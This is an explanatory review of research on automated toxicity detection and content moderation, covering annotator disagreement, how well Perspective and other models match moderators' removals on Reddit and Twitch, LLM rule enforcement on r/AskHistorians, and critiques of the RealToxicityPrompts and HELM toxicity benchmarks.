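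Cultural background also affects what people consider hateful. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, Von Der Wense and Lauscher found significant differences when people from different cultures labeled the same 300 memes in five languages. Berezin and colleagues point out that in some settings a mildly disrespectful remark to an elder or a teacher causes more trouble than open swearing, which elsewhere can be a sign of friendship.

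Chen and Lee conducted the largest of these studies, a reanalysis of the survey by Kumar and his co-authors. They kept 16,221 US respondents and 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Respondents rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said whether it should stay or be removed, or answered "depends on the context". The data contain about five ratings per comment.

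Chen and Lee first compared people who had judged the same comments. The estimated probability of wanting a comment removed was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. It was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents and 0.31 for others. It was also higher for Asian (0.39), Black (0.35) and Hispanic (0.33) respondents than for white respondents. The ranking of Asian above Black respondents is doubtful, because the paper's regression table shows a larger effect for Black respondents.

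These differences are small and come only from comments on which respondents disagreed. Everyone gave the same answer about removal for 54,910 comments, more than half the total. Most of the remaining disagreement seems to be between individuals rather than groups. Overall agreement on removal was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14, and a gap of three percentage points between women and men can't account for much of the disagreement.

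### Simulating different teams of moderators

Chen and Lee then simulated what would happen if different mixtures of people made the decisions. In each run, they drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen composition, such as 90% men. For each comment that anyone on the team had rated, they randomly picked one team member who had rated it and followed that person's answer about removal. They ran the simulation 2,000 times for each composition.

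To see who benefited, they compared each group's own toxicity ratings before and after the removals:

toxicity reduction = (average rating of all comments − average rating of comments left up) / average rating of all comments

If women rate all the comments at 1.0 on average and the surviving ones at 0.8, the toxicity reduction for women is 20%.

As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. The reduction for men was highest when men dominated the team. The other groups also benefited more when their own members made more of the decisions.

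The researchers also built teams to match real populations. With a team that resembled the US population, toxicity fell by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a mostly male team that matched Reddit's moderators in gender, age and education, it fell by 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. The reduction was therefore much smaller for women with the second team, but almost the same for men.

Black and LGB users fared worst even with the representative team. Across the four populations Chen and Lee tried, the reduction for Black users was 10.6% to 13.5%, the lowest of any racial group. For LGB users it was 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB users did as well as others only when about 40% of the team was LGB. When removing a comment took three votes out of five, that share rose to about 70%, and Black users needed a team that was about 60% Black to do as well as white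 users.

Members of a minority group are still outnumbered on an annotation team that represents the whole population. If a comment bothers Black readers much more than others, a randomly chosen annotator usually won't be bothered by it, and a majority vote gives even less weight to the objections of those who are. A platform that recruits annotators in proportion to the population may therefore still fail the groups that receive much of the abuse.

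However, part of the effect's size may come from how the simulation measures it. With about five ratings per comment, a group's average rating of a comment often depends on one or two people, and one of them can be the simulated moderator if the moderator belongs to that group. People tend to remove what they personally find toxic, so each removal lowers the average of the moderator's own group more than any other group's. This would happen even if men and women had identical standards and differed only as individuals. Chen and Lee don't describe leaving the moderator's own rating out of the average. For the rules that need several votes, they mostly used estimated decisions, but they adjusted these to follow each group's toxicity ratings, so the problem may remain there too.

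The simulation also can't show how any real community would moderate, and Chen and Lee say clearly that their figures don't estimate outcomes on any platform. Respondents said what should be removed in general, not what broke the rules of r/science or r/RoastMe, and they weren't answering as members of either. In 27% of the ratings, they said the answer depended on the context. The main analysis counts these ratings as leaving the comment up. The results were similar when the researchers counted them as removal, but it's still unknown what those respondents would have decided if they had known where the comment came from. The team matched to Reddit's moderators was made up of survey respondents with similar demographics, who may never have moderated anything.

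### Demographic groups and online communities

Researchers often call demographic groups "communities", which makes it easy to treat evidence about these groups as evidence about online communities. When Chance and Chang write that no system reliably agrees with "community judgment", they mean the judgment of Black people, women or LGBTQ people who labeled the posts. These annotators volunteered through networks for people in AI research and didn't share a forum, a set of rules or a moderator. Six to nine of them judged each slur.

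Communities can have different norms even when their members share an identity. For example, one subreddit for gay men might be a support group that bans every slur because many of its members have heard those words from their families. In another, members might greet each other with the same words and tell newcomers who complain to relax. Replacing straight annotators with gay ones might help a model recognise friendly uses, but their labels wouldn't indicate which subreddit allows them.

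People's standards can also change while their demographics stay the same. The newcomers to r/NeutralPolitics, for example, wrote much more politely there than in other political subreddits. This is evidence of how people write rather than how they judge others, but it suggests that a community can have a large effect on the same person.

Evidence about demographic groups is still relevant to communities. A forum whose members are mostly Black will probably contain more African-American English, so a model that misreads the dialect will make more mistakes there. In that case, the outside annotators are wrong about what the community accepts. Disagreement can also come from within the community. Women in a mostly male forum may want more comments removed than its moderators do, and a model that followed the moderators perfectly would still leave many women dissatisfied.

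Researchers could separate the effects of community norms and demographics by asking members and outsiders to judge comments from several subreddits under each subreddit's rules, with the same mix of genders, races and ages in both groups. If community norms matter most, women and men who belong to the same subreddit should agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. If demographics matter most, women inside and outside the subreddit should give similar answers. Researchers could also show half of the outsiders the full thread to measure how much of the remaining gap comes from missing context.

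## How well do toxicity models match what moderators remove?

A model trained on outside annotators' toxicity labels would still not fully match moderators' decisions, even if the annotators judged toxicity exactly as the community's members do. Moderators also remove spam, off-topic comments and badly formatted posts, and they leave some toxic comments up.

### The best score a toxicity detector can get

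Imagine a detector that flags every toxic comment and nothing else, in a community whose moderators remove every comment that breaks a rule. If the removals are the correct answers, the detector scores

recall = P(toxic | violation) = toxic violations / all violations

precision = P(violation | toxic) = toxic violations / all toxic comments

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(toxic | violation) is the probability that a comment is toxic given that it breaks a rule.

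Suppose the community has 1,000 comments, of which 100 break a rule, 80 are toxic, and 55 are both. The detector identifies toxicity perfectly, so it flags all 80 toxic comments and no others. It catches 55 of the 100 violations, a recall of 55%, and 55 of its 80 flags are violations, a precision of about 69%. It misses 45 violations, such as advertisements, and wrongly flags 25 toxic comments that the community permits. Its F1 is only 0.61.

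A real detector also makes mistakes. If it catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of the others, whether or not they break a rule, its recall is

0.80 × 0.55 + 0.02 × 0.45 ≈ 0.45

and its precision falls to about 0.54. Better toxicity detection could recover the 10 points of recall lost to these mistakes. The other 45 points are missing because the detector is looking for something other than rule violations.

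### NormVio

Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, compared toxicity models with real removals on Reddit. They collected up to 500 recent comments from each moderator of the 100,000 subreddits with the most subscribers. They kept the moderator comments that replied to a removed comment and either gave the number of the broken rule or quoted its text. They looked up the removed comments in Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, and matched each with up to two comments that moderators had left up under the same post.

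The resulting dataset, NormVio, has 52,012 comments, of which moderators had removed 20,137. Park and her co-authors report 3,234 subreddits. *CPL-NoViD* (He, May and Lerman, 2023) counts only 2,310, presumably because the higher figure includes removals whose text was missing from the archive. Most of the subreddits contributed few examples.

The researchers trained classifiers on the rules that Fiesler and colleagues had sorted by hand, then used them to identify what kind of rule each comment had broken. The nine types were incivility, harassment, hate speech, trolling, spam, format, content, off-topic, and "meta-rules", such as a ban on downvoting. The rules were spread fairly evenly over these types, but the removals were concentrated on incivility and harassment.

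Only 55% of the removed comments had broken rules on incivility or hate speech, and hate speech alone accounted for a small minority. The 55% is a rough estimate of P(toxic | violation). It may be too low because harassment and trolling are counted separately, and many of those comments were probably toxic too.

Perspective missed 42% of all violations. A model the researchers trained only on removals for incivility and hate speech missed 34%, so learning about abuse from moderators' own decisions helped only somewhat. Perspective's result overstates how well it would work in practice, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each type of rule to get the highest F1. For spam, they could pick a threshold low enough to flag many polite comments. A forum with a single threshold would probably catch fewer violations or wrongly flag many more comments.

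Another toxicity model might well have missed many of the same comments. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that Perspective's scores on tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an openly available toxicity model, and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's Moderation API.

Park and colleagues also trained models on all nine types. When they added the subreddit's name to the comment, F1 for incivility rose by 8 points, possibly because the model learned how much rudeness each community tolerates.

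The researchers' analysis of harassment suggests that at least some of the improvement came from learning which rule moderators cite, rather than what they permit. Giving the model the subreddit's name corrected its labels for 154 comments that it had wrongly classified as harassment, and moderators had removed 106 of these for incivility. For example, moderators of r/classicwow, a gaming subreddit, removed a comment that called someone a "stupid idiot" under the rule "Be civil and respectful." None of the subreddit's eight rules is specifically about harassment, so the model could learn from the name that "incivility" was the right label. It is unclear how much of the 8-point gain for incivility has the same cause.

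Earlier messages in the conversation helped less consistently. They helped most with format rules, where they kept the model from mistaking other violations for bad formatting. In one case, somebody asked where to buy a product and then answered their own question with a link. Together the two messages look like an advertisement, but the answer alone might look like a badly formatted link.

### Removals without a stated reason

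NormVio includes only removals for which a moderator publicly cited a rule. Moderators have a reason to explain a formatting rule to someone who might post again correctly, but they may ban someone for posting slurs without explaining why. So the dataset probably undercounts severe abuse.

Suppose moderators remove 700 abusive comments and 300 others, and explain 10% of the abusive removals and 20% of the others. A dataset of explained removals would contain 70 abusive comments and 60 others, so abuse would make up 54% of the dataset but 70% of all removals.

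Park and her co-authors checked for bias in a pilot by comparing replies that named a rule with replies from which they had to infer it, and found nearly the same mix of violations. But moderators had written all of these replies publicly, so the comparison doesn't cover removals made without a reply. The archive also lacked the text of another 20,727 removed comments, perhaps because moderators or bots had deleted many of them before it could save them. The direction of the bias is uncertain, since bots also remove a lot of spam without comment.

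Live-stream chat on Twitch is a useful comparison because researchers could record moderators' actions whether or not anyone explained them. In *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 4,583 moderated messages from popular channels. They excluded messages that were moderated within one second, probably by bots. Three annotators who regularly used live-streaming platforms then identified the rule each message had broken.

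Harassment and discrimination accounted for 30% of the messages with an agreed label, and excessive or repetitive posting for 21%. Another 11% mentioned other streamers, and 7% were in the wrong language. A further 12% fell into a catch-all "incivility" category, which included messages that annotators could not match to a specific rule. So even without NormVio's requirement of a cited rule, a large share of removals had little to do with toxicity. However, repetitive posting may matter more on Twitch than on Reddit because Twitch chat moves so fast.

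Moon and colleagues also tested four toxicity models on the harassment and discrimination messages alone. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5, caught 39% of them, and the best model, an OpenAI content filter, caught 55%. (The paper's results table seems to have precision and recall swapped, but its text describes these figures as detection rates.) Missing context can't fully explain the misses, because the annotators chose these labels after seeing only the message itself. Many messages were very short or full of slang and typing errors. These results are for 2022 tools, but they show that a real detector can miss much of the abuse it was meant to find.

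Researchers can also use a language model to supply the missing reasons. For *MoMoE* (2025), the researchers gave GPT-4o removed comments with their context and asked only which of the subreddit's rules each comment had broken. This doesn't require a moderator to have cited a rule, but the prompt also included the fact that moderators had removed the comment, so the model is likely to name a rule even if the removal was a mistake.

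### Violations that moderators leave up

Moderators don't remove every violation, although the calculation at the start assumed that they do. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated how many violations moderators miss in 97 popular subreddits. The researchers looked for violations of the eight norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had found almost everywhere on Reddit, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry.

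The researchers trained one classifier for each of 97 subreddits to predict which comments moderators would remove. Trained crowd workers then checked a sample of the comments that at least 80 of the classifiers marked for removal. The researchers estimate that moderators removed about 5% of violating comments in 2016–17 and about 11% in December 2020. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political comments and misogynistic or vulgar ones.

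When moderators miss violations, a toxicity model can look much less precise than it is. Suppose moderators in the invented community remove a random tenth of the 100 violations. The perfect detector still flags 80 comments, but moderators have removed only five or six of them, so its precision against removals is about 7% instead of 69%. Its recall stays at around 55%. The detector and the rules are unchanged, and most of the additional flags counted as wrong are on comments that moderators would have removed if they had seen them.

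The real removal rate may be somewhat higher than Park, Seering and Bernstein estimate. Their crowd workers applied the same eight norms to every subreddit, including one against telling people they are too sensitive. Some subreddits allow comments that break one or more of these norms, so moderators may have read and approved some of the supposed violations.

Asking people which comments they would remove avoids the problem of unread comments. In the survey data that Chen and Lee reanalysed, Perspective's scores predicted individual respondents' decisions with an AUC of 0.66. AUC is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen "remove" decision above a randomly chosen "keep" decision, so guessing would score 0.5. A model given the text scored 0.74, and one also given information about the respondent scored 0.84. Toxicity scores were therefore only a modest guide even to people's general opinions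 about removal, given without applying any community's rules.

### Is there a model for each rule?

Cao, Domingo and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need*, looked for models that could enforce 41 rules from r/atheism, r/movies and r/AskHistorians, where members expect detailed answers to questions about history. Simple scripts could enforce four of the rules, such as a ban on reposts. For each of the others, the researchers looked through the top 20 search results on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

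| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Model usable as it is | Model needs changes | No model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to toxicity | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Other | 30 | 6 | 13 | 11 |

Even for rules about toxicity, existing models often needed adapting. r/atheism forbids harassment but allows swearing, and r/movies lets members quote offensive lines from films if they use quotation marks. For rules about other things, the researchers found a suitable model for spoilers but none for low-effort posts or homework questions. The best match for spam was trained on text messages and would need further training to recognize self-promotion on Reddit.

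A model with a suitable description on Hugging Face may still not work well. Cao and colleagues tested two of the models that seemed usable without changes. The one for sexual and other sensitive content had 57% precision and 92% recall, and the one for jokes had 56% precision and 45% recall.

Only 7 of the 41 rules were about toxicity, but moderators may use these rules more than the others. In NormVio, abuse made up a much larger share of removals than of rules.

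### Language models and the moderators of r/AskHistorians

A general-purpose language model could save moderators from finding a separate model for each rule. Cao and her co-authors tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on 23 rules from r/AskHistorians. They gave the models a description of one rule at a time and asked whether a post violated it. Llama 2 also received a few examples, which helped it more than they helped GPT-4.

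A volunteer moderator from the subreddit compiled the test set of 101 questions and 134 comments, mostly taken from a similar subreddit with different rules. It had 11 to 13 clear violations of nearly every rule and 21 posts that broke none. For about half the rules, both models had precision or recall below 70%. Recall was 27% for the rules on homework and privacy.

These figures are imprecise. For a rule with 11 violations, a recall of 27% means the model found three, and finding one more would have raised recall to 36%. Precision may also look worse than it was. The moderator labeled each post only with its most relevant or severe violation, so a comment consisting of a joke counted as a violation of the rule on jokes but not of the rule requiring depth. A model that flagged the comment for lacking depth would be right, but this would apparently count as an error. But the test left out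 borderline cases, and including them would have made it harder.

The researchers then showed the results to 11 of the subreddit's 36 active moderators and asked whether they would use each model for each rule. A majority usually considered a model useful if its precision and recall were both above 70%. By this standard, at least one of the two models was useful for 17 of the 23 rules. The other six rules covered homework, privacy, the scope of questions, partial answers, digressions and sources.

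The moderators showed only fair agreement with each other (Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.34). Some wanted high precision because wrong flags would add to their work, while others wanted high recall to catch what the team had missed. Cao and colleagues conclude that moderators want high recall for complex rules such as plagiarism and high precision for simple ones such as the rule on jokes. But one moderator they quote said that flags for plagiarism or poor sourcing had to be right almost every time because checking them takes so long.

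Most of the moderators were enthusiastic about having even an imperfect assistant, as long as they knew its weaknesses. The models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do in 2026, but the moderators' requirements may have changed less.

### Testing detectors against Facebook's policy

Hate speech detectors can also depart from written rules about hate speech. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested several against Facebook's November 2022 hate speech policy, which had 41 guidelines in four tiers, with the most severe content in Tier 1.

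Graduate students searched existing datasets for hateful examples that matched each guideline. Where they found too few, they wrote more or generated them with GPT-3. They initially found only three examples for the ban on offering to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The researchers also selected non-hateful examples that closely resembled the hateful ones. Other students checked the matches, which left 4,796 hateful and 2,908 non-hateful examples.

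The table shows the average error rates for Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5, and for OpenAI's Moderation API.

| Tier | Example of what it covers | Hateful examples missed by Perspective | Hateful examples missed by OpenAI | Non-hateful examples flagged by Perspective | Non-hateful examples flagged by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparing people to insects | 35% | 22% | 65% | 31% |
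| 2 | Saying that one despises a group | 34% | 30% | 74% | 24% |
| 3 | Denying a group jobs | 66% | 50% | 54% | 27% |
| 4 | Offering to change sexual orientation | 49% | 46% | 50% | 17% |

OpenAI's model and Perspective both missed fewer hateful examples in the two most severe tiers, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that models prioritise severe content. The results for OpenAI's model seem to support this. It flagged 78% of hateful examples and 31% of non-hateful ones in Tier 1, compared with 50% and 27% in Tier 3. But Perspective flagged 65% of both kinds in Tier 1, so its flags did not distinguish hateful from non-hateful text there. With its threshold raised to 0.7, Perspective flagged fewer non-hateful examples but missed between 60% and 90% of the hateful ones, depending on the tier.

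The test was deliberately difficult, and it wasn't quite a fair test of a toxicity model. Some of the "non-hateful" examples were offensive remarks about groups that Facebook's policy doesn't protect. Perspective could be right to label these toxic, even though a hate speech detector shouldn't flag them.

Many of the missed examples were calmly worded. One said that pregnant women "should not get any promotion at work", and another promised that therapy could "cure" gay people. All the models failed on about half of the examples for the guideline against offering such therapy.

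Some of the mismatch came from the training data. A model trained on nine public hate speech datasets missed 45% of the hateful examples in the researchers' test. When the researchers added half of HateModerate to its training data and tested it on the other half, it missed 22%, and its rate of wrong flags fell from 41% to 34%. It did about as well as before on older test sets. But students labeled the examples in HateModerate by whether they thought each one fit Facebook's written guidelines, so the test doesn't measure how closely any model matches what Facebook's moderators remove.

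### What platforms need and what researchers study

*Detecting Abusive Language on Online Platforms* (Nakov, Nayak and colleagues, 2021) compares the policies of ten companies and services with research on detecting abusive language. Arora and colleagues published a later version in 2023. The survey lists 19 subjects that platform policies may cover, including hate speech, impersonation, human trafficking, revenge porn and medical advice. The research it reviews mainly concerns hate speech, offensive language, aggression, toxicity and cyberbullying.

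Moderation needs also vary between platforms. The policy of Patient, a health forum, covers medical advice but not spam, while the reverse is true of Reddit's and Twitch's policies. Nakov and colleagues emphasise most that platforms must remove unlawful content, which a model can't recognise from the meaning of the words alone. An advertisement for cannabis seeds, for example, may be legal in one country and illegal in another.

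A few years later, *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) still found little research on some other content that platforms moderate, such as sexually explicit posts and posts about illicit substances.

The survey probably overstates how neglected some subjects are. Spam detection, for instance, has a large literature, but researchers on abusive language seldom treat it as part of their field. Most of the survey's authors worked for Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software, so they had a commercial interest in concluding that existing research doesn't meet platforms' needs.

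### Is missing spam a failure?

Developers of toxicity models could reply that they built the models to find the worst content, not to replace moderators. Missing an advertisement is not a failure at that task.

This is a good reply to much of the evidence. A forum can use a spam filter for advertisements and a simple script for banned links, and leave off-topic posts to its moderators. A threat that stays up for an hour usually does more harm than a post with the wrong tag. Moderators also seem to miss most personal attacks, so a model that found only those could still help them a great deal.

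Some studies need to identify toxic comments rather than all removed comments. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with moderators of seven large subreddits to invite people to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour. They invited only people whose comments moderators had removed for being highly toxic. If they had invited everyone with a removed comment, the chatbot would have discussed hostility with people who had only broken a formatting rule.

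The reply doesn't excuse a model's errors on the content it was built to detect, such as the harassment that Perspective missed on Twitch. It also doesn't address toxic comments that a community permits. A model can find every insult in r/RoastMe and still be useless to the subreddit's moderators, because the community allows insults. Nor does the reply justify researchers presenting a high score on toxicity labels as evidence that a model can do most of a moderator's job.

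The share of a forum's removals that a toxicity model would miss depends mainly on which rules its members break. Moderators could estimate it by counting how many of 100 recent removals were toxic. A good model might catch most of what they remove if 90 were toxic, but if only 20 were, even a perfect model would miss about 80% of it.

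## What have critiques of toxicity benchmarks found?

A moderator can overrule a toxicity model when it flags the wrong comment on a forum. Researchers also use these models for measurement, for example to track how hostile politicians have become or to rank language models by how much abuse they produce. They may score millions of texts and read only a few, so the model's mistakes can end up in the published results. Some of the best-known benchmarks, the fixed tests researchers use to compare systems, rely on Perspective for their scores.

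### Construct validity

An instrument has construct validity if there is good evidence that it measures what its users want to measure. Bathroom scales that give the same reading every morning are consistent, but they are still a poor measure of fitness. For a toxicity model, good evidence would start with a definition precise enough to test and labels that follow it. The scores should also behave as the definition implies. If toxic comments are defined as those that make people leave, more people should leave after a comment with a high score than after one with a low score.

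Hartmann and colleagues looked for such evidence in a survey of 241 papers that use or study Perspective.

| How the papers used Perspective | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluated language models with it | 61 |
| Measured online discussion with it | 50 |
| Filtered training text with it | 29 |
| Criticised it | 18 |

These counts are approximate. One researcher sorted the papers, mostly from the passages that mentioned the tool. A language model also sorted them as a check, and it agreed on the type of use only 80% of the time.

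The 83 comparisons can't establish that Perspective measures toxicity. In a typical comparison, researchers run Perspective on a labelled dataset and count how often it agrees with the labels. High agreement with hate speech labels shows that Perspective tracks hate speech. Toxicity labels usually descend from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme, so if Perspective agrees with them, that shows the model learned the scheme. The scheme could still be wrong, and Jigsaw's instructions to annotators had already replaced the "and" in its definition of toxicity with "or".

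### Do toxic comments make people leave?

Jigsaw's definition assumes that toxic comments tend to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues doubt this. They cite the experiment in which people spent less time on social media once toxic posts were gone from their feeds, and a study of Facebook and Twitter in which hostility towards the other political side was the strongest predictor of how often people shared a post.

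There is also evidence for Jigsaw's assumption. *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* used Perspective to score 32,882 tweets that Donald Trump posted between June 2015 and January 2021, then compared each day's scores with his number of followers the next day. It concluded that incivility puts people off. Because it used Perspective's own scores, the study comes close to testing whether high-scoring text repels readers. But people can stop following a politician and keep arguing about him, and daily follower counts can't rule out other causes, such as the events that angered him that day.

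Both sets of findings could be right, because the same comment can make one reader leave and another reply repeatedly. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw wrongly treated toxicity as a property of the text, when it depends on the reader. This matters for moderation because communities attract different readers. For example, most people who would leave r/RoastMe over an insult have already left or never joined.

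### What does a score of 0.8 mean?

Perspective's scores don't correspond to how common toxicity is in any real setting, even though they look like probabilities. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic.

Suppose that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity in that balanced dataset, and that a forum's comments differ from it only in how many are toxic. If p is the share of toxic comments on the forum, then for a comment with score s

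odds of being toxic = s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

With s = 0.8, the first factor is 4. On a forum where 20% of comments are toxic, the second is 0.25, so the comment has a 50% chance of being toxic. On a forum where 2% are toxic, the chance is about 8%. A researcher who reads 0.8 as "probably toxic" would be wrong about most comments with that score on the second forum.

Scores aren't comparable across languages either. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, and another in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A long text that began politely and ended with a threat would probably have scored low.

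Despite these problems, the scores can still help a moderator sort comments on one forum, because the moderator can read from the top of the list and stop when the flags are no longer helpful. The problems are more serious for a study that applies a single threshold to many sites or languages and reports the result as the share of toxic comments on each.

### The same sentences, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, so the same text could receive a different score later. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts.

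The critiques began with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Gehman and co-authors published in 2020 to test how readily language models produce toxic text. The team scored sentences from the web with Perspective, selected about 100,000, with 25,000 in each quarter of the range from 0 to 1, and cut each sentence in two. To test a model, researchers give it the first part as a prompt and score its continuation with Perspective.

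The published dataset had 21,744 prompts with toxicity scores above 0.5. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, only 11,676 were above 0.5. They call this a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The change was greatest among the most toxic full sentences. The number scoring in the top quarter of the range fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

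Changes to Perspective also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a benchmark run at Stanford, tests language models on many tasks, one of which uses 1,000 of these prompts. When a new model was added, HELM scored its continuations with the current version of Perspective but kept the old scores for earlier models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

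A difference of 1.7 percentage points corresponded to twelve places in the table, so the models in that part of it were nearly tied, and the ranking was fragile even without retraining. The least toxic models hardly changed position. Cohere, where the researchers worked, made many of them.

Scores also changed for some methods of making language models less toxic. One of these, UDDIA, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Researchers calculate this by generating 25 continuations for each prompt, taking the highest toxicity score among them, and averaging these maximums over all prompts. A few months after publication, the same continuations scored 23.6%. Researchers who propose such methods often copy the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. If Perspective has since started giving the same text lower scores, a new method can look better than the old ones without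 being any better.

Rescoring only the continuations creates another error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they keep the 2020 labels for the prompts, the "toxic" group includes thousands that the newer version of the scoring tool rates as non-toxic. Models produce less abuse in response to non-toxic prompts, so they seem safer than they would if the same version had scored both prompts and continuations.

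Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since people invent new slurs that an old model would miss. Some of the 10,000 prompts may also have been wrongly flagged in 2020. But Perspective had no public version numbers and Jigsaw didn't announce every update, so researchers often couldn't tell that the model had changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated texts with the date of scoring, and keeping a control set of sentences to rescore whenever a new model is added to a benchmark. If the control scores change, all the older models need rescoring too, which will be impossible after Perspective closes.

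### Toxicity scores as a measure of incivility

Many political scientists use toxicity scores to measure incivility, which usually means hostile or disrespectful language towards opponents, institutions or social groups. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) used Perspective to score all 1.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress since 2009 and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Other researchers have since reused the scored tweets, including in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, a study of retweeting.

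Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested Perspective on incivility in congressional tweets and found a maximum F1 of 0.33, which Hartmann and colleagues cite. At that score, the tool makes about four mistakes, either flagging civil tweets or missing uncivil ones, for every uncivil tweet it correctly flags.

Much of the mismatch seems to come from what each concept includes. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* reports that posts with high Perspective scores were mostly profanity and insults, while posts that scored high on a measure built for political hostility attacked parties or politicians. A senator who calmly calls the other party traitors is uncivil but uses no word that a toxicity model would react to strongly. One who writes "hell of a damn good win for our farmers" swears but attacks nobody.

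The problem extends beyond Twitter. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) had people annotate American news for civility and found Perspective inadequate for measuring degrees of incivility there. *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Snurb, 2024) reports that the political communication researcher Patrícia Rossini, at a 2024 conference, criticised research for concentrating on blatant forms of incivility, such as name-calling and profanity, and said that tools like Perspective follow the same generic ideas.

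American politicians may still have become less civil, since even a poor measure can rise when the thing it is meant to track rises. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) used a language model, checked against human coding, to label about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. Severe incivility rose from about 2.7% of tweets in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–22. Their main findings about which parties were most uncivil held when they replaced GPT-4.1 with a different model. This makes a rise in the US more plausible, but it can't confirm the figure of 23% because the study covered different years and many more countries.

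Researchers still use toxicity as a stand-in for incivility. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) calls this common practice, uses Detoxify, and reports that Perspective gives consistent results. This agreement is weak support because Detoxify's developers trained it on data from public competitions run by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, so the two tools are likely to share mistakes. The study's separate measure of hostility, which matched experts' judgments 74% of the time in earlier work, is a better check.

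*Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* cites Rajadesingan and co-authors' work on political subreddits as evidence that Perspective identifies toxicity about as well as people do. But the paper uses toxicity as a proxy for incivility, and accurate toxicity scores don't show that it is a good proxy. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of Facebook comments, avoids this problem by measuring toxicity and respectfulness separately. It uses Perspective to score the toxicity of single comments, and GPT-4 to judge whether the exchange stayed respectful, given the comment, the original post and all the replies.

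Hate speech raises the same difficulty. Perspective's "identity attack" score comes closer to hate speech than its toxicity score does, and some researchers use it while acknowledging that identity attack and hate speech aren't quite the same thing. Hartmann and colleagues object most to papers that use the toxicity score to answer a question about hate speech, incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the difference. They cite a test in which Perspective could recognise antisemitism only at a very basic level.

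### One tool as filter, labeller and judge

In Tech Brew's interview *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. She described RealToxicityPrompts as the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models.

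Before training a model, developers score a large collection of web text with Perspective and remove what it flags. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have done this, and that Cohere has used a related method. Other researchers use Perspective's scores as labels, either to train a new toxicity classifier or to teach a language model which words to avoid. The finished models are often tested with RealToxicityPrompts, which used Perspective to select its sentences and also uses it to grade the continuations. A classifier that has learned to copy Perspective's mistakes will therefore score well for repeating them.

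An invented example shows how the errors go unnoticed. Two language models each write 1,000 replies, of which 20 are toxic. Perspective flags all the toxic replies, but it also flags 2% of harmless replies in standard English and 10% of those in African-American English. The first model writes only in standard English, while the second writes 200 of its harmless replies in African-American English.

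First model: 20 + 0.02 × 980 ≈ 40 flagged replies

Second model: 20 + 0.02 × 780 + 0.10 × 200 ≈ 56 flagged replies

The second model seems 40% more toxic, although the two are equally toxic. Suppose its developers filter its training text with Perspective and retrain it, and it stops using the dialect. Its score falls to 40, so the filter appears to have worked. Only a different measure, such as ratings by people who speak the dialect, would show that the model is no less toxic and has lost part of its language.

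Filtering training data with Perspective removes the most text from communities whose harmless language it over-flags, including speakers of African-American English and LGBTQ people. Hartmann and colleagues, drawing on Xu et al. (2021), argue that the resulting models are worse at understanding and producing these communities' language. If so, these communities could be harmed both by the toxicity model, which needlessly flags their posts, and by a language model that later replaces it, which may have been trained on too few of their posts to interpret them accurately.

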